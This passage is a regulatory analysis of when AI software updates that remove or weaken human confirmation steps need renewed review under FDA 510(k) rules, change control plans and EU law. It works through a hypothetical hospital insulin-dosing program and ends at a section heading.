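# When an AI Update That Removes a Human Checkpoint Should Be Reviewed Again

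## What a human checkpoint is and how an update can remove one

Much of the AI software in hospitals, banks and public offices proposes something (a dose of a drug, a credit decision, a match between two faces) that a person confirms before anything happens. Regulators and buyers often accept such a system partly because that person is there. But an update after approval can remove the person's confirmation, or make it rarer, without changing the system's accuracy or stated purpose. Somebody then has to decide whether the old judgement of safety still holds, and whether the software's maker may decide that alone. The main answers so far come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the European Union's medical device rules, and the EU AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in 2024.

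### Confirming, stopping and watching

A human checkpoint is a point at which a system's output takes effect only after a person has confirmed it or had a real chance to stop it. The term is narrower than the more common "human in the loop", which people apply to almost any arrangement that involves a person.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these arrangements by what would happen if the person did nothing. If nothing would happen, the person is a "gate". If the output would go through anyway, the person is a "switch", who can divert the process but isn't needed for it to run. They place the border between levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Baum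 and Laux argue that this single step up the scale changes the kind of causal role the person has.

A gate, which holds an action until a person approves it, is always a human checkpoint. A switch, which lets a person stop an action that would otherwise go ahead, is a checkpoint only if the person has a real chance to use it. Deciding whether they do takes judgement. A ten-minute hold with an alarm at the nurses' station probably qualifies, but a two-second message on an unattended screen does not.

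Baum and Laux focus on whether someone can step in before a particular output takes effect, and the time that passes matters much less. A pharmacist's review of a day's orders in one batch is therefore a checkpoint, though a slow one, if the orders are released only afterwards. An audit of last week's doses is monitoring after the fact, which falls outside the definition however careful it is. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a similar line between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, and systemic oversight, such as a designer who watches for declining performance over many cases and eventually retrains the model. The designer's work protects future patients, but not the patient whose report has already gone out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry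 out tasks by themselves, calls it "notification" when a system asks a person about an irreversible action it has already taken.

A mere right to intervene also falls short. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out in its current wording, happens to contain all of these arrangements side by side. Paragraph 4 requires that the people in charge of oversight can monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt with a stop button or something similar. None of this holds an output back while nobody presses the button. Paragraph 5 does. It covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, and it forbids the user of such a system to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. (Police, migration, border and asylum uses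 can escape this where the law considers it disproportionate.)

Baum and Laux point out that a person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without looking, is still a gate but provides no meaningful oversight, and that a well-run switch may protect people better. The powers of the person at the checkpoint matter too. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the human as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for something a program consults while it runs. They class the arrangement as trivial monitoring if the human can only halt the program, and as endpoint action if the human supplies the final answer. On this scheme, a nurse who can only accept or refuse a proposed dose has a weaker role than one who can also change it, so an update that deleted the edit box but kept the confirm button would weaken the checkpoint without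 removing it.

Makers have good reasons for wanting fewer confirmations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who must approve one prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and recommends that developers relax approval requirements for AI agents that demonstrate reliability. Removing a checkpoint can therefore be a considered safety decision. The problem is quiet removal, in which a change ends or thins out a human checkpoint but nobody presents or records it as a change to safety. This may happen without any intent to mislead, as when a release note sincerely describes the change as "fewer interruptions".

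### Who decides, and compared with what

Any rule about changes has to separate those the maker analyses itself from those that need a fresh review, meaning a new assessment by a regulator or another outside assessor. For changes it analyses itself, the maker writes down its reasons and files them.

A 510(k) is the notification through which most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives manufacturers a flowchart for deciding whether a change to a device's software requires a new one. Every path ends at "new 510(k)" or "document". A manufacturer that reaches "new 510(k)" may not sell the changed device until the FDA has cleared it, while one that reaches "document" records why it thinks no new submission is necessary and goes ahead with the change.

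On the second path, American quality rules still require manufacturers to review and approve their design changes and to keep records, which an FDA investigator can ask to see. But nobody outside the company has to agree before the change reaches patients, and quite possibly nobody outside ever reads the records. The company also makes the first decision about which path applies. If an update removes a nurse's confirmation, employees of the company that decided to remove it are the first to judge whether it mattered.

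A rule also needs a baseline, the earlier version with which each update is compared. The baseline has to be the last version that outside reviewers assessed, rather than the previous release, because small changes can add up. Suppose a program asks for confirmation of every dose, then only of changes above 5%, then above 10%, then above 20%. Each release differs only a little from the one before, so a maker could honestly file each step as minor. Under the FDA's guidance, manufacturers should compare each modified device with the one in their most recently cleared 510(k), and should submit a new 510(k) once the accumulated changes cross the threshold.

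The baseline an update is compared with can be old. In a recent *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA compared Glucommander, a program that recommends insulin doses to hospital staff, with the version it had cleared under the number K152300. That version was cleared on 4 August 2017, according to a list of related devices in Innolitics' *GlucoCare Intensive Glycemic Control System*, a page in a private database of FDA records. A baseline is also only as useful as its description. The Glucommander summary is explicit about the clinician's role, which is to accept, modify or disregard each recommendation and to give all insulin by hand. If it had described only the dosing formula, a later reviewer could not have used it to tell that an update had removed the clinician's confirmation.

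In Europe, the corresponding reference point is the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before sale. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, because a broader one leaves fewer later changes outside it. He also notes that general-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants, usually have no such assessment, so a test that compares an update with a baseline has no baseline to use.

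### A hospital program and five updates

The rules are easier to compare using a single case, here a hypothetical hospital program that proposes insulin doses. Too much insulin can drop a patient's blood sugar to a dangerous level within hours, and too little leaves it high. Real programs of this kind keep a person in the decision. For example, EndoTool's recommendations go to the bedside nurse for confirmation, according to the diabetes educators' association ADCES. The FDA cleared the cloud version on 1 May 2026, and the FDA summary, which Innolitics reproduces, leaves final dose decisions to the healthcare professional.

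The imaginary program differs from Glucommander in two ways. Glucommander applies fixed rules and does not control any infusion pump. The imaginary one runs on a trained model that also reports when it is unsure of its answer, and it passes a confirmed dose straight to the pump. A nurse confirms every dose. In the 20% of cases where the model reports being unsure, the program also calls a doctor, who must agree before the dose goes ahead. A regulator has assessed this version, so it is the baseline. The maker then considers five updates, each on its own:

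1. The update deletes the nurse's confirmation.
2. The nurse confirms only those proposals that would change the dose by more than 20%.
3. The program accepts a proposal by itself if the nurse has not answered within 60 seconds.
4. The program has always had an "auto-confirm" setting, which hospitals could turn on. The update changes its default from off to on.
5. A new model replaces the old one and reports being unsure in 5% of cases instead of 20%. Nothing on the screen changes.

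Update 1 clearly removes the checkpoint. Update 2 keeps it but lets most cases bypass it. Update 3 crosses the line that Baum and Laux draw between levels 5 and 6, because a patient now gets insulin if the nurse doesn't respond, whereas before the patient got none. The nurse still has a real chance to stop a bad dose when standing at the screen, but no chance when busy with the patient in the next bed.

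Update 4 adds no feature. It changes a setting that the regulator may well have seen when it assessed the baseline. Schnurr describes a similar case from recruitment. A personnel department uses the vendor's configuration screen to lower the cut-off for shortlisting candidates, which may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

Update 5 keeps the exact wording of the rule "call a doctor when the model is unsure" and changes only the model the rule depends on. Schnurr again describes a similar case. In his imagined hospital, one vendor's program sorts patients into risk classes, and another vendor's program uses those classes to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. When the first vendor recalibrates its model, the ward alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them.

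Staff may also not notice updates 3, 4 and 5. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) observe in *Update Opacity* that users learn over time how a system behaves and can keep expecting the earlier version's behavior after an update. For example, a nurse who still believes that every dose waits for her response will see no reason to hurry back to the screen.

### Counting the wrong doses

A short formula gives the number of wrong doses that reach patients:

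wrong doses = N × e × (1 − c × q)

N is the number of proposals, e is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors that the program sends to a person, and q is the share of those that the person catches. The numbers that follow are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. For simplicity, the formula treats all wrong doses as equally bad and assumes that nurses correct every error they catch and never change a correct dose to a wrong one.

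This calculation leaves out the doctor for now. With 1,000 proposals and an error rate of 4%, the model produces 40 wrong doses. The nurse sees all of them (c = 1) and catches 60%, or 24, so 16 get through. Update 1 sets c to zero, so the nurse sees none of them and all 40 get through.

Suppose that under update 2, half of the errors are in proposals above the 20% threshold. The nurse sees 20 wrong doses and catches 12, so 28 of the 40 reach patients. The model is as accurate as before, so testing it alone would show no difference between the two versions.

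The quantity c is a share of errors, which can be very different from the share of proposals. A threshold that removes nine in ten of the nurse's confirmations does little harm if the remaining ones cover nearly all the mistakes. But it is doubtful that the size of a dose change is a good guide to mistakes. If a patient stops eating and needs half the usual insulin, and the program proposes the usual amount, the proposed change is zero and nobody has to confirm it. Five 15% increases in a row also double the dose without any reaching 20%.

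In this example, the nurse could not make up the loss by paying closer attention to fewer requests. Even if she caught every error she saw, the 20 she never saw would get through, compared with 16 before the update. A better model could make up for it, but its error rate would need to fall from 4% to about 2.3% under update 2, or to 1.6% or lower if the nurse's confirmation were removed entirely. The more errors a checkpoint used to catch, the more the model has to improve to make up for losing it.

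The effects of updates 3 and 4 depend on what people do. Under update 3, if a quarter of the wrong doses time out before the nurse answers, c falls to 75% and 22 wrong doses get through. Under update 4, if auto-confirm was off everywhere before and the wards that handle three quarters of the wrong doses keep the new default, c falls to 25% and 34 get through.

The example for update 5 includes the doctor again, as a second checkpoint for the 16 wrong doses the nurse misses. Suppose half of them are among the 200 cases per thousand that the old model sent her because it reported being unsure, and she catches three quarters of the wrong doses she sees. She then stops 6, and 10 reach patients. The new model sends her 50 cases per thousand. If those include only a quarter of the 16 wrong doses, she stops 3, and 13 reach patients.

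That assumes the new model makes as many mistakes as the old one. It may make fewer, and the referral rate could have dropped from 20% to 5% because fewer cases are uncertain. The rate could equally have dropped because the model is wrong just as often but refers fewer of its mistakes. The only way to tell is to compare the model's proposals with the correct doses.

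## The FDA's 510(k) test of whether a change could affect safety

The FDA requires a new 510(k) when a change to a device it has cleared could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This test applies to every change, and there is no special rule for updates that remove a human checkpoint. The manufacturer submits the 510(k) and waits for clearance, unless the FDA has already authorised the change under a predetermined change control plan. For changes that don't meet the test, the FDA relies on manufacturers to review, test and record the changes themselves under its quality-system rules.

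Rebecca Nipper of the FDA (2017) gave the reasons for this test in a webinar for manufacturers. Medical technology was changing fast, and the agency wanted flexibility instead of a rigid list of the types of change that need its review. It also wanted patients to get modified devices promptly. This is a strong argument, because anyone who writes such a list has to guess in advance which changes will matter, and will probably send harmless ones for review while leaving out dangerous ones that nobody had thought of. Unlike a rule that covers all confirmations, a test of possible effect can also distinguish a confirmation that protects patients from one that only annoys staff.

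For many changes, including many to software design, the FDA considers compliance with the quality-system rules enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Congress has also told the agency to request only necessary information in a 510(k) and to consider the least burdensome way for a manufacturer to show that its device should be cleared.

### The regulation and the software flowchart

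The test comes from a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3). A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material or energy source. It must also submit one for a major change in intended use, meaning what the maker says the device is for. An insulin program that no longer waits for a nurse still doses insulin for the same patients, so its maker would probably argue that the intended use hasn't changed. The need for a new 510(k) would then depend mostly on whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

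The FDA acknowledges that manufacturers and its own staff sometimes interpret "significant" and "major" differently. It first published guidance on the regulation in 1997. In October 2017 it replaced that guidance with a new general version and added a separate one for software. Neither is binding, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the regulation.

The word "could" sets a low threshold. A change can meet it even if the manufacturer expects no harm, and a significant improvement counts as much as a significant deterioration. Suppose the maker of the insulin program deleted the nurse's confirmation to make dosing significantly safer, because nurses kept overriding correct doses. The maker would need a new 510(k) on the basis of that intention alone. If it deleted the confirmation to save nurses time instead, it would still have to work through the flowchart to determine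 whether it needed one.

If a manufacturer's assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, it must submit a new 510(k) even when every routine test succeeds. If the assessment shows that the change could not, but a test then gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer must go through the flowchart again.

The first two questions in the software flowchart identify changes that probably need no new 510(k). Question 1 covers changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device. Question 2 covers changes that only return the device to the specifications of the version last cleared. Updates that remove a confirmation will rarely fit either description. One exception would be removing a confirmation that the maker added after clearance, since that might only restore the cleared version.

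Question 3a concerns new and modified risks. The manufacturer should expect to submit a new 510(k) if all three of these criteria hold:

1. The change creates or modifies a hazard, a hazardous situation or a cause of one in the manufacturer's risk management file.
2. The possible harm is at least serious, for example an injury that needs professional treatment.
3. The most recently cleared device does not already keep that risk at an acceptable level through its risk controls, the measures (technical or human) that the maker relies on for this purpose.

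For the second criterion, the manufacturer should assess the risk before mitigation, that is, without counting any controls. If the insulin pump has a hard limit on units per hour, the manufacturer has to consider how much harm a wrong dose could do without that limit.

The manufacturer may not be able to rely on the harm being rare, either. In the FDA's view, software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics can't give their probability. A manufacturer that can't estimate the overall probability of harm should estimate the risk from severity alone. This reasoning fits an ordinary programming bug better than a trained model, whose error rate the manufacturer can measure on test cases. A manufacturer with good measurements could reasonably argue that it can consider probability too.

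Question 3a may not send update 1, which deletes the nurse's confirmation, to the FDA. The update modifies a hazardous situation, and dangerously low blood sugar is a serious harm. But the third criterion refers to the controls in the *cleared* device, where the nurse kept the risk acceptable. Read literally, the criterion isn't met, so the manufacturer moves on to the next question.

Question 3b matters most for human checkpoints. The manufacturer has to decide whether the change creates or requires a new risk control, or modifies an existing one, for a situation that could result in significant harm. If it does, a new 510(k) is likely to be required. Adding a redundant control, or enhancing one that already worked, usually doesn't require one. The FDA's wording covers creating and modifying controls but doesn't mention removing them. Still, it would be strange to require a new submission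 when a manufacturer weakens a control but not when it removes the control entirely.

Question 4 covers clinical functionality and the performance specifications tied to the intended use, such as response times, reliability and limits of operation. In one FDA example, an improved algorithm for detecting life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care needs a new 510(k) because it changes how well the device detects them. The FDA also says that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risk profile stay the same. This could matter for a maker that swaps one trained model for another.

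The manufacturer compares each update with the last cleared device, so small relaxations add up. When a release contains several changes, the manufacturer assesses each separately and then all of them together. If an update improved the insulin model but also required fewer confirmations from the nurse, the manufacturer would have to assess the lost confirmations separately and couldn't simply report that the two changes balanced out.

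### Human steps in the FDA's own examples

The FDA attached 24 hypothetical examples to the software guidance, and several involve tasks a person used to do. Example 4.3, the closest to a removed checkpoint, describes a laboratory analyser that receives specimen IDs from other systems. An ID with invalid characters can lead to a mix-up between patients. In the cleared version, an operator had to determine whether a result record had an invalid ID, and the FDA describes this manual control as adequate. After the update, the software detects the invalid ID, warns the operator, withholds the result and logs the event.

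The FDA calls for a new 510(k) here, even though the new version looks at least as cautious as the old one. The software now performs a check that a person used to perform. If it failed to identify the invalid characters, patients could lose their results or get incorrect ones, and their doctors could make the wrong treatment decisions. Update 1 to the insulin program goes further by removing the nurse's check without replacing it with an automated one.

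Examples 4.1 and 4.2 describe the same surgical robot. It has two sets of position sensors and stops moving if their readings differ by more than a set amount. Sometimes it stops when nothing is wrong. In both examples, the manufacturer changes the software to reduce these false stops.

In example 4.1, the manufacturer widens the tolerance, so the tip of the instrument can travel further before the robot halts. The manufacturer analyzes the wider tolerance and finds it safe, but the FDA still expects a new 510(k) because the cleared device needed the tighter tolerance to control a serious risk. In example 4.2, the manufacturer keeps the same tolerance and improves the calculation of movement, so that brief, normal disturbances no longer trigger the stop. The robot still detects every real fault it did before, so the answer to question 3b is no, and the manufacturer continues to question 4.

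In examples 4.2 and 4.3, the update leaves a person with less to do. The surgeon had to press an override button to continue after each false stop, and has to do so less often with the improved software. But the button only let the surgeon get past a safety measure that had gone off needlessly, while the laboratory operator's check was itself a safety measure. The FDA's answers therefore depend on whether the action controlled a risk of serious harm, and on whether the control still does everything it did in the cleared device and works in the same way. They don't depend on how many human actions an update removes.

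Two examples about alarms have different outcomes because the possible harms differ in seriousness. In example 5.7, a manufacturer adds a "snooze" button to a dialysis machine that lets staff silence a low-risk alarm for a set time and put off responding. The manufacturer can probably just document the change, because the alarm is low-risk and the criteria for setting it off stay the same. In example 4.5, a manufacturer replaces a single blockage alarm on an infusion pump with two, which tell staff whether the blockage is upstream or downstream. This change is plainly meant to help, but it needs a new 510(k) because the alarm controls a risk of significant harm.

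In Example 3.2, a brain monitor displays two calculated measures beside the raw trace, and the manufacturer removes one of them after a survey by its marketing staff indicated that customers didn't use it in clinical decisions. The FDA accepts that the removal creates no new risk and modifies no existing one, so the manufacturer continues to question 3b. But in describing the device, the FDA says that neurologists use both measures to reach a decision, and it doesn't explain how to reconcile this with the survey.

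Removing a number that nobody looks at affects no one, but removing a confirmation step can matter even if nurses accept 99% of the proposed doses. A nurse who accepts 99 doses and stops the hundredth has protected a patient. To argue that nurses don't really use the confirm button either, a manufacturer would need to know what happened in the 1% of cases where the nurse said no.

These examples are weak evidence for how the FDA would decide a real case. Each one illustrates a single question, and the FDA warns that an earlier question might already have led to a new 510(k). Examples 3.2 and 4.2 also stop before the end of the flowchart, so neither shows that the manufacturer could make the change without a submission.

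### Workflow changes and the general guidance

The FDA's companion document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), covers labelling, hardware, materials and other non-software changes. Two of its questions come closer to describing a human checkpoint than anything in the software flowchart.

Question B2 covers changes in the control mechanism, which the FDA defines as "the manner by which the actions of a device are directed". The FDA says almost all such changes could significantly affect safety and effectiveness, so they usually need a new 510(k). The definition seems to fit update 1 well, since the pump delivers a dose when a nurse confirms it before the update, and the software alone directs the pump afterwards. But the FDA's examples are changes of technology, such as replacing analog control with digital or pneumatic control with electronic, and it calls changes of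 this type "more revolutionary than evolutionary". A manufacturer could argue that deleting a confirmation screen is neither a change of technology nor revolutionary.

Question B5 covers other design changes, including changes to the user interface. The FDA expressly includes changes to a user's workflow, meaning the tasks people perform to complete their work, and asks manufacturers to consider how these changes affect risk. It says that changes intended only to make users more comfortable typically need no new 510(k), although some affect how the device functions and could therefore affect safety. A maker that classed update 1 as a comfort change because it reduces interruptions would have to explain why delivering a dose without waiting for a nurse doesn't change how the device functions.

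A design change under B5 leads to four further questions. Under B5.1, the manufacturer considers whether the change significantly affects how the device is used. The FDA's discussion focuses on less-trained users and new environments, such as a move from hospital to home. It doesn't discuss updates that leave nobody performing a task, but that seems like a larger change in use than giving the task to someone with less training.

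Under B5.2, the manufacturer looks for new risks and significant changes in existing ones. An existing risk can change significantly if it moves from one category of acceptability to another, and the FDA counts such a move whether the manufacturer assesses the risk before or after accounting for risk controls. B5.2 suits update 1 better than question 3a in the software guidance does. Removing the nurse doesn't change the risk of a wrong insulin dose before controls, but it raises the risk that remains after them.

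Under question B5.3, a new 510(k) is likely if bench tests and simulations aren't sufficient to validate the new design and the manufacturer needs clinical data. Under B5.4, a new 510(k) is also likely if routine testing produces unexpected safety problems, or if the change requires new test methods or acceptance criteria. Suppose the insulin program's maker originally tested it only on the assumption that a nurse would see each dose. To show that the program can work unattended, the maker would probably need new acceptance criteria, and perhaps data from real wards. Either would make a new 510(k) likely.

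But update 1 is a software change, and the FDA says that the general guidance doesn't address software changes. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the workflow language in B5 doesn't apply to a change made purely in code, and use only questions 1 to 4 of the software flowchart. The two documents aren't completely separate, though. The general guidance includes a new image reconstruction algorithm for a CT scanner as one of its examples of a changed operating principle.

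Both guidances apply when a software change comes with a change in hardware or labelling. According to Nipper and the FDA's written guidance, a submission is likely to be necessary if either guidance leads to "new 510(k)". In the webinar, Nipper gave the example of a new mode for an infusion pump. The manufacturer would use the software guidance for the new code and the general guidance for the change in the pump's specifications. If the product were only software, the manufacturer would need the general guidance only if the new mode also required a change in the labelling or the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for).

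Update 1 probably needs new labelling. If the instructions state that a nurse confirms every dose, the manufacturer has to rewrite them, which changes the directions for use. Under the general guidance, the manufacturer then does a risk assessment that considers who uses the device and how, when and where they use it. So the change to the manual can bring the removal of the confirmation under the general guidance, even though the workflow question in B5 was written for other kinds of change. But if the old manual stated only that "clinicians supervise dosing", the manufacturer might see no need to change it.

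### When removing a clinician's review creates a device

For some software, US law already makes a clinician's review decisive. In 2016, Congress excluded certain programs that support clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's account of the rules, describes the exclusion as having four criteria, and a program has to meet all of them:

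1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns, such as a heart trace.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives that person recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

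The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria, but not the criteria themselves, on 6 January 2026. It reissued the guidance with a small correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency didn't seek public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

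Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the January text, gives the example of a program that lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure. It matches the patient's records to practice guidelines and gives the doctor enough information to check the match. The FDA doesn't regard this program as a device. If an update had the program order the first treatment on the list by itself, it would become a device. It would replace a professional's judgement instead of supporting it, which fails the third criterion, and nobody would review the basis of the recommendation before it took effect, which defeats the purpose of the fourth.

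The 510(k) test for changes wouldn't govern that update, because the FDA has never cleared an earlier version to compare it with. The maker would be introducing a device for the first time, so 21 CFR 807.81(a)(2) would require it to submit a 510(k) unless that type of device was exempt.

Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options fails the third criterion and is legally a device. But the FDA said in January that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Several of its examples assume that a person makes the final decision. In one, a program drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, and the plan should be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a professional. If an update removed that step, the program would no longer match the example, and its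 maker could no longer count on the FDA not to enforce the rules.

Software can fall under the FDA's rules even if a doctor has to confirm its output. In another of the FDA's examples, a program gives doctors a ranked list of treatments for depression. The doctor chooses the treatment and has plenty of time to do so. But the FDA considers the program a device because the doctor can't independently review the basis of the list. The program doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify the studies that best match the patient. An update that removed supporting evidence could therefore bring a program under regulation, even if it kept every confirmation step.

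In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for manufacturers, FDA staff explained that they consider both the level of automation and how urgent the decision is. Urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, because people have no time to weigh other information. A program that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain can thus benefit from the FDA's leniency, but not one that does the same for acute back pain after an accident. The National Law Review notes that the FDA used to treat urgency mainly under the third criterion and has now moved it to the fourth, which concerns whether the professional can really review the recommendation.

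The hypothetical insulin program was a device from the start because it proposes a specific dose, the decision is urgent, and it passes the confirmed dose to a pump. The FDA also treats a simpler product as a device, a calculator that helps diabetic patients work out their own insulin before meals, partly because the decision is time-critical. Removing the nurse from the hospital program therefore doesn't change its status as a device, and the 510(k) test for changes still applies.

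The boundary also depends on what makers intend their software to enable, and they can claim this more easily than they can demonstrate it. At the town hall, FDA staff said that software built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. They had no specific recommendations on what usability testing would demonstrate this, although the FDA may request evidence from such testing if it has doubts.

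### What goes into the file

The 2017 guidances are still current, but the quality rules they cite have changed. The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, so the section numbers that both guidances cite for design changes and records are out of date. That month, the FDA was still publishing the general guidance, with a note at the front in which it encourages manufacturers to check the new rule. The general guidance still refers manufacturers to the software guidance for software changes.

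Manufacturers must still document a change that needs no new 510(k), and the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions* describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar". According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* page, the duty to control design changes now comes from 21 CFR 820.10(c) and Clause 7 of the ISO standard. Nipper told manufacturers that the general guidance includes sample documentation showing that a complicated change calls for a fuller record than a simple one.

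The bigger difference is that FDA inspectors may now read internal audits, supplier audits and reports of management reviews, which the old rule exempted from inspection. Suppose an internal auditor at the insulin company had questioned the decision to file update 1 without a submission, and managers had discussed the objection and overruled it. The file on the update might contain only the final reasoning, but an inspector can now ask for the audit and the management review as well.

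How often inspectors will do so is unclear. *Understanding FDA’s Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026) reports that on 2 February the FDA also introduced a risk-based method for both routine and for-cause inspections. Its instructions list management reviews and internal audits. But Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) points to an older policy under which inspectors would not read or copy audit reports during routine inspections. The FDA's website still listed that policy as current the day after the new rule took effect.

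The FDA may also learn of a filed change from the manufacturer's next 510(k). When a later change requires a submission, the manufacturer should also describe the other changes it has made since the last clearance, if they are of a kind that the first 510(k) would have covered. For example, the FDA says that a reworded warning belongs in the new submission but a different resistor on a circuit board doesn't. The removal of a nurse's confirmation of every insulin dose surely belongs there too. But by then hospitals may have used the program without that confirmation for years, and a manufacturer that never needs another 510(k) never has to give the FDA this description.

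## The FDA's plans for changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that files an update in its own records may never have to tell the FDA about it. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer instead describes future updates, and the tests each must pass, when it applies to the FDA to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without another submission.

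There are good reasons to review a series of changes before it begins. If a maker plans to raise the threshold for a nurse's confirmation from 5% to 20% in small steps, a reviewer who sees the whole plan can object to the 20% at the start. The maker also has to commit to a pass mark before it knows the results, so it can't pick one that the new version happens to meet. And patients get improvements sooner. The drawback is that the reviewer has to judge the new software before anyone has built or tested it.

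### The law and the three parts of a plan

The FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper on devices that use machine learning, whose makers often want to retrain them on new data. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 515C, a change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) doesn't need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared. The same goes for devices that need premarket approval, a separate and stricter route to market. The FDA may insist that a plan include labelling for safe use as the device changes, performance requirements for the changes, and a duty to give notice if the device doesn't function as intended under the plan. (The EU AI Act has its own exemption for changes that a provider determined in advance.)

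The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a non-binding guidance, gives the details for AI devices. The FDA said in its notice of publication that it had revised the 2023 draft to clarify, among other things, what labels and public summaries should disclose about a plan. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still recommends that a plan have the same three parts.

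The first part, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans and states how the device should perform after each. The maker of the insulin program might write that it will retrain the dosing model once a year on data from new hospitals, and that the retrained model will get no more than 4% of doses wrong.

The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the acceptance criteria it sets beforehand. The test data should be independent of the training data, represent the patients and settings the device is for, and generally come from several sites that didn't supply training data. A model trained at two university hospitals would need testing at other sites, and the FDA would want to know which ones before it authorised the plan.

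In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe and effective.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and its decision has to cover each listed change. If the manufacturer doesn't resolve problems the FDA finds with the plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

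### Which changes can go into a plan

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA doesn't list every suitable change, but it wants each one to be specific enough to test against criteria set in advance. A proposal to "improve the workflow" would be too vague. The changes can affect more than accuracy, since the FDA recommends warning users on the label that updates may alter the device's "performance, inputs, or use".

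A change in intended use is harder to include in a plan. The FDA expects to examine a plan mainly after it has found that the new device has the same intended use as its predicate, the device already on the market with which a 510(k) compares it. This order suggests, but doesn't establish, that a plan isn't meant to allow a new intended use. If so, what a plan can cover depends heavily on how the maker words the intended use. A maker that described its program as "recommending insulin doses to nurses" would struggle to include a version that doses without a nurse. It would have less trouble if it had written "managing insulin in hospital patients".

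The guidance covers both automatic and manual changes to an AI model. These terms describe how an update gets into the device, not who confirms the device's output. A change is automatic if the software makes it by itself, as when a model keeps learning from new patients, and manual if people review the change or decide on it. A program that updates itself every night could therefore still require a nurse to confirm every dose, and one that goes through months of human review before each release could dose patients without human supervision.

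Automatic changes could still weaken a checkpoint. For example, the insulin program could learn which proposals nurses always accept and stop asking about them. No employee of the manufacturer would have decided to remove those confirmations, so only the people who wrote and reviewed the plan could have considered beforehand whether the program should be allowed to remove them.

### Labels, public summaries and departures from the plan

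The FDA recommends stating on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. As the manufacturer carries out the plan, it should update the label where appropriate to describe the changes it has made, the evidence for them and the device's current performance. It should also explain how users will learn about changes, for example through new instructions or a version history. A nurse who read the label could then learn that her confirmation was no longer needed.

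The device's public summary should also describe the plan, including the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance each change must reach. Outsiders can therefore find out what a manufacturer may change, apart from trade secrets. They will have more trouble finding out how common the plans are, because the FDA's page for the reissued guidance gives no total. In December 2024, however, the agency noted that most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning.

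A manufacturer deviates from its plan if it doesn't or can't follow it. Suppose the protocol for the insulin program calls for tests at five hospitals and the manufacturer runs them at three. The change is on the authorised list, but the manufacturer hasn't made it in the authorised way, so the change will probably need a new submission before release. If the manufacturer releases the update without one, the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan will generally also require a new submission.

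The consequences are milder for a change that the plan doesn't mention. The manufacturer goes back to the 510(k) questions, which may lead to a new submission. A company with a plan for retraining its model could still delete the nurse's confirmation and argue that the deletion only needs documenting.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to reread the impact assessment before making an unlisted change, to see whether the change introduces or significantly modifies a safeguard that the plan depends on. If the insulin maker had argued that retraining was acceptably safe because a nurse confirms every dose, removing that confirmation would undermine the argument for all future retraining.

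### Could a plan include the removal of a confirmation?

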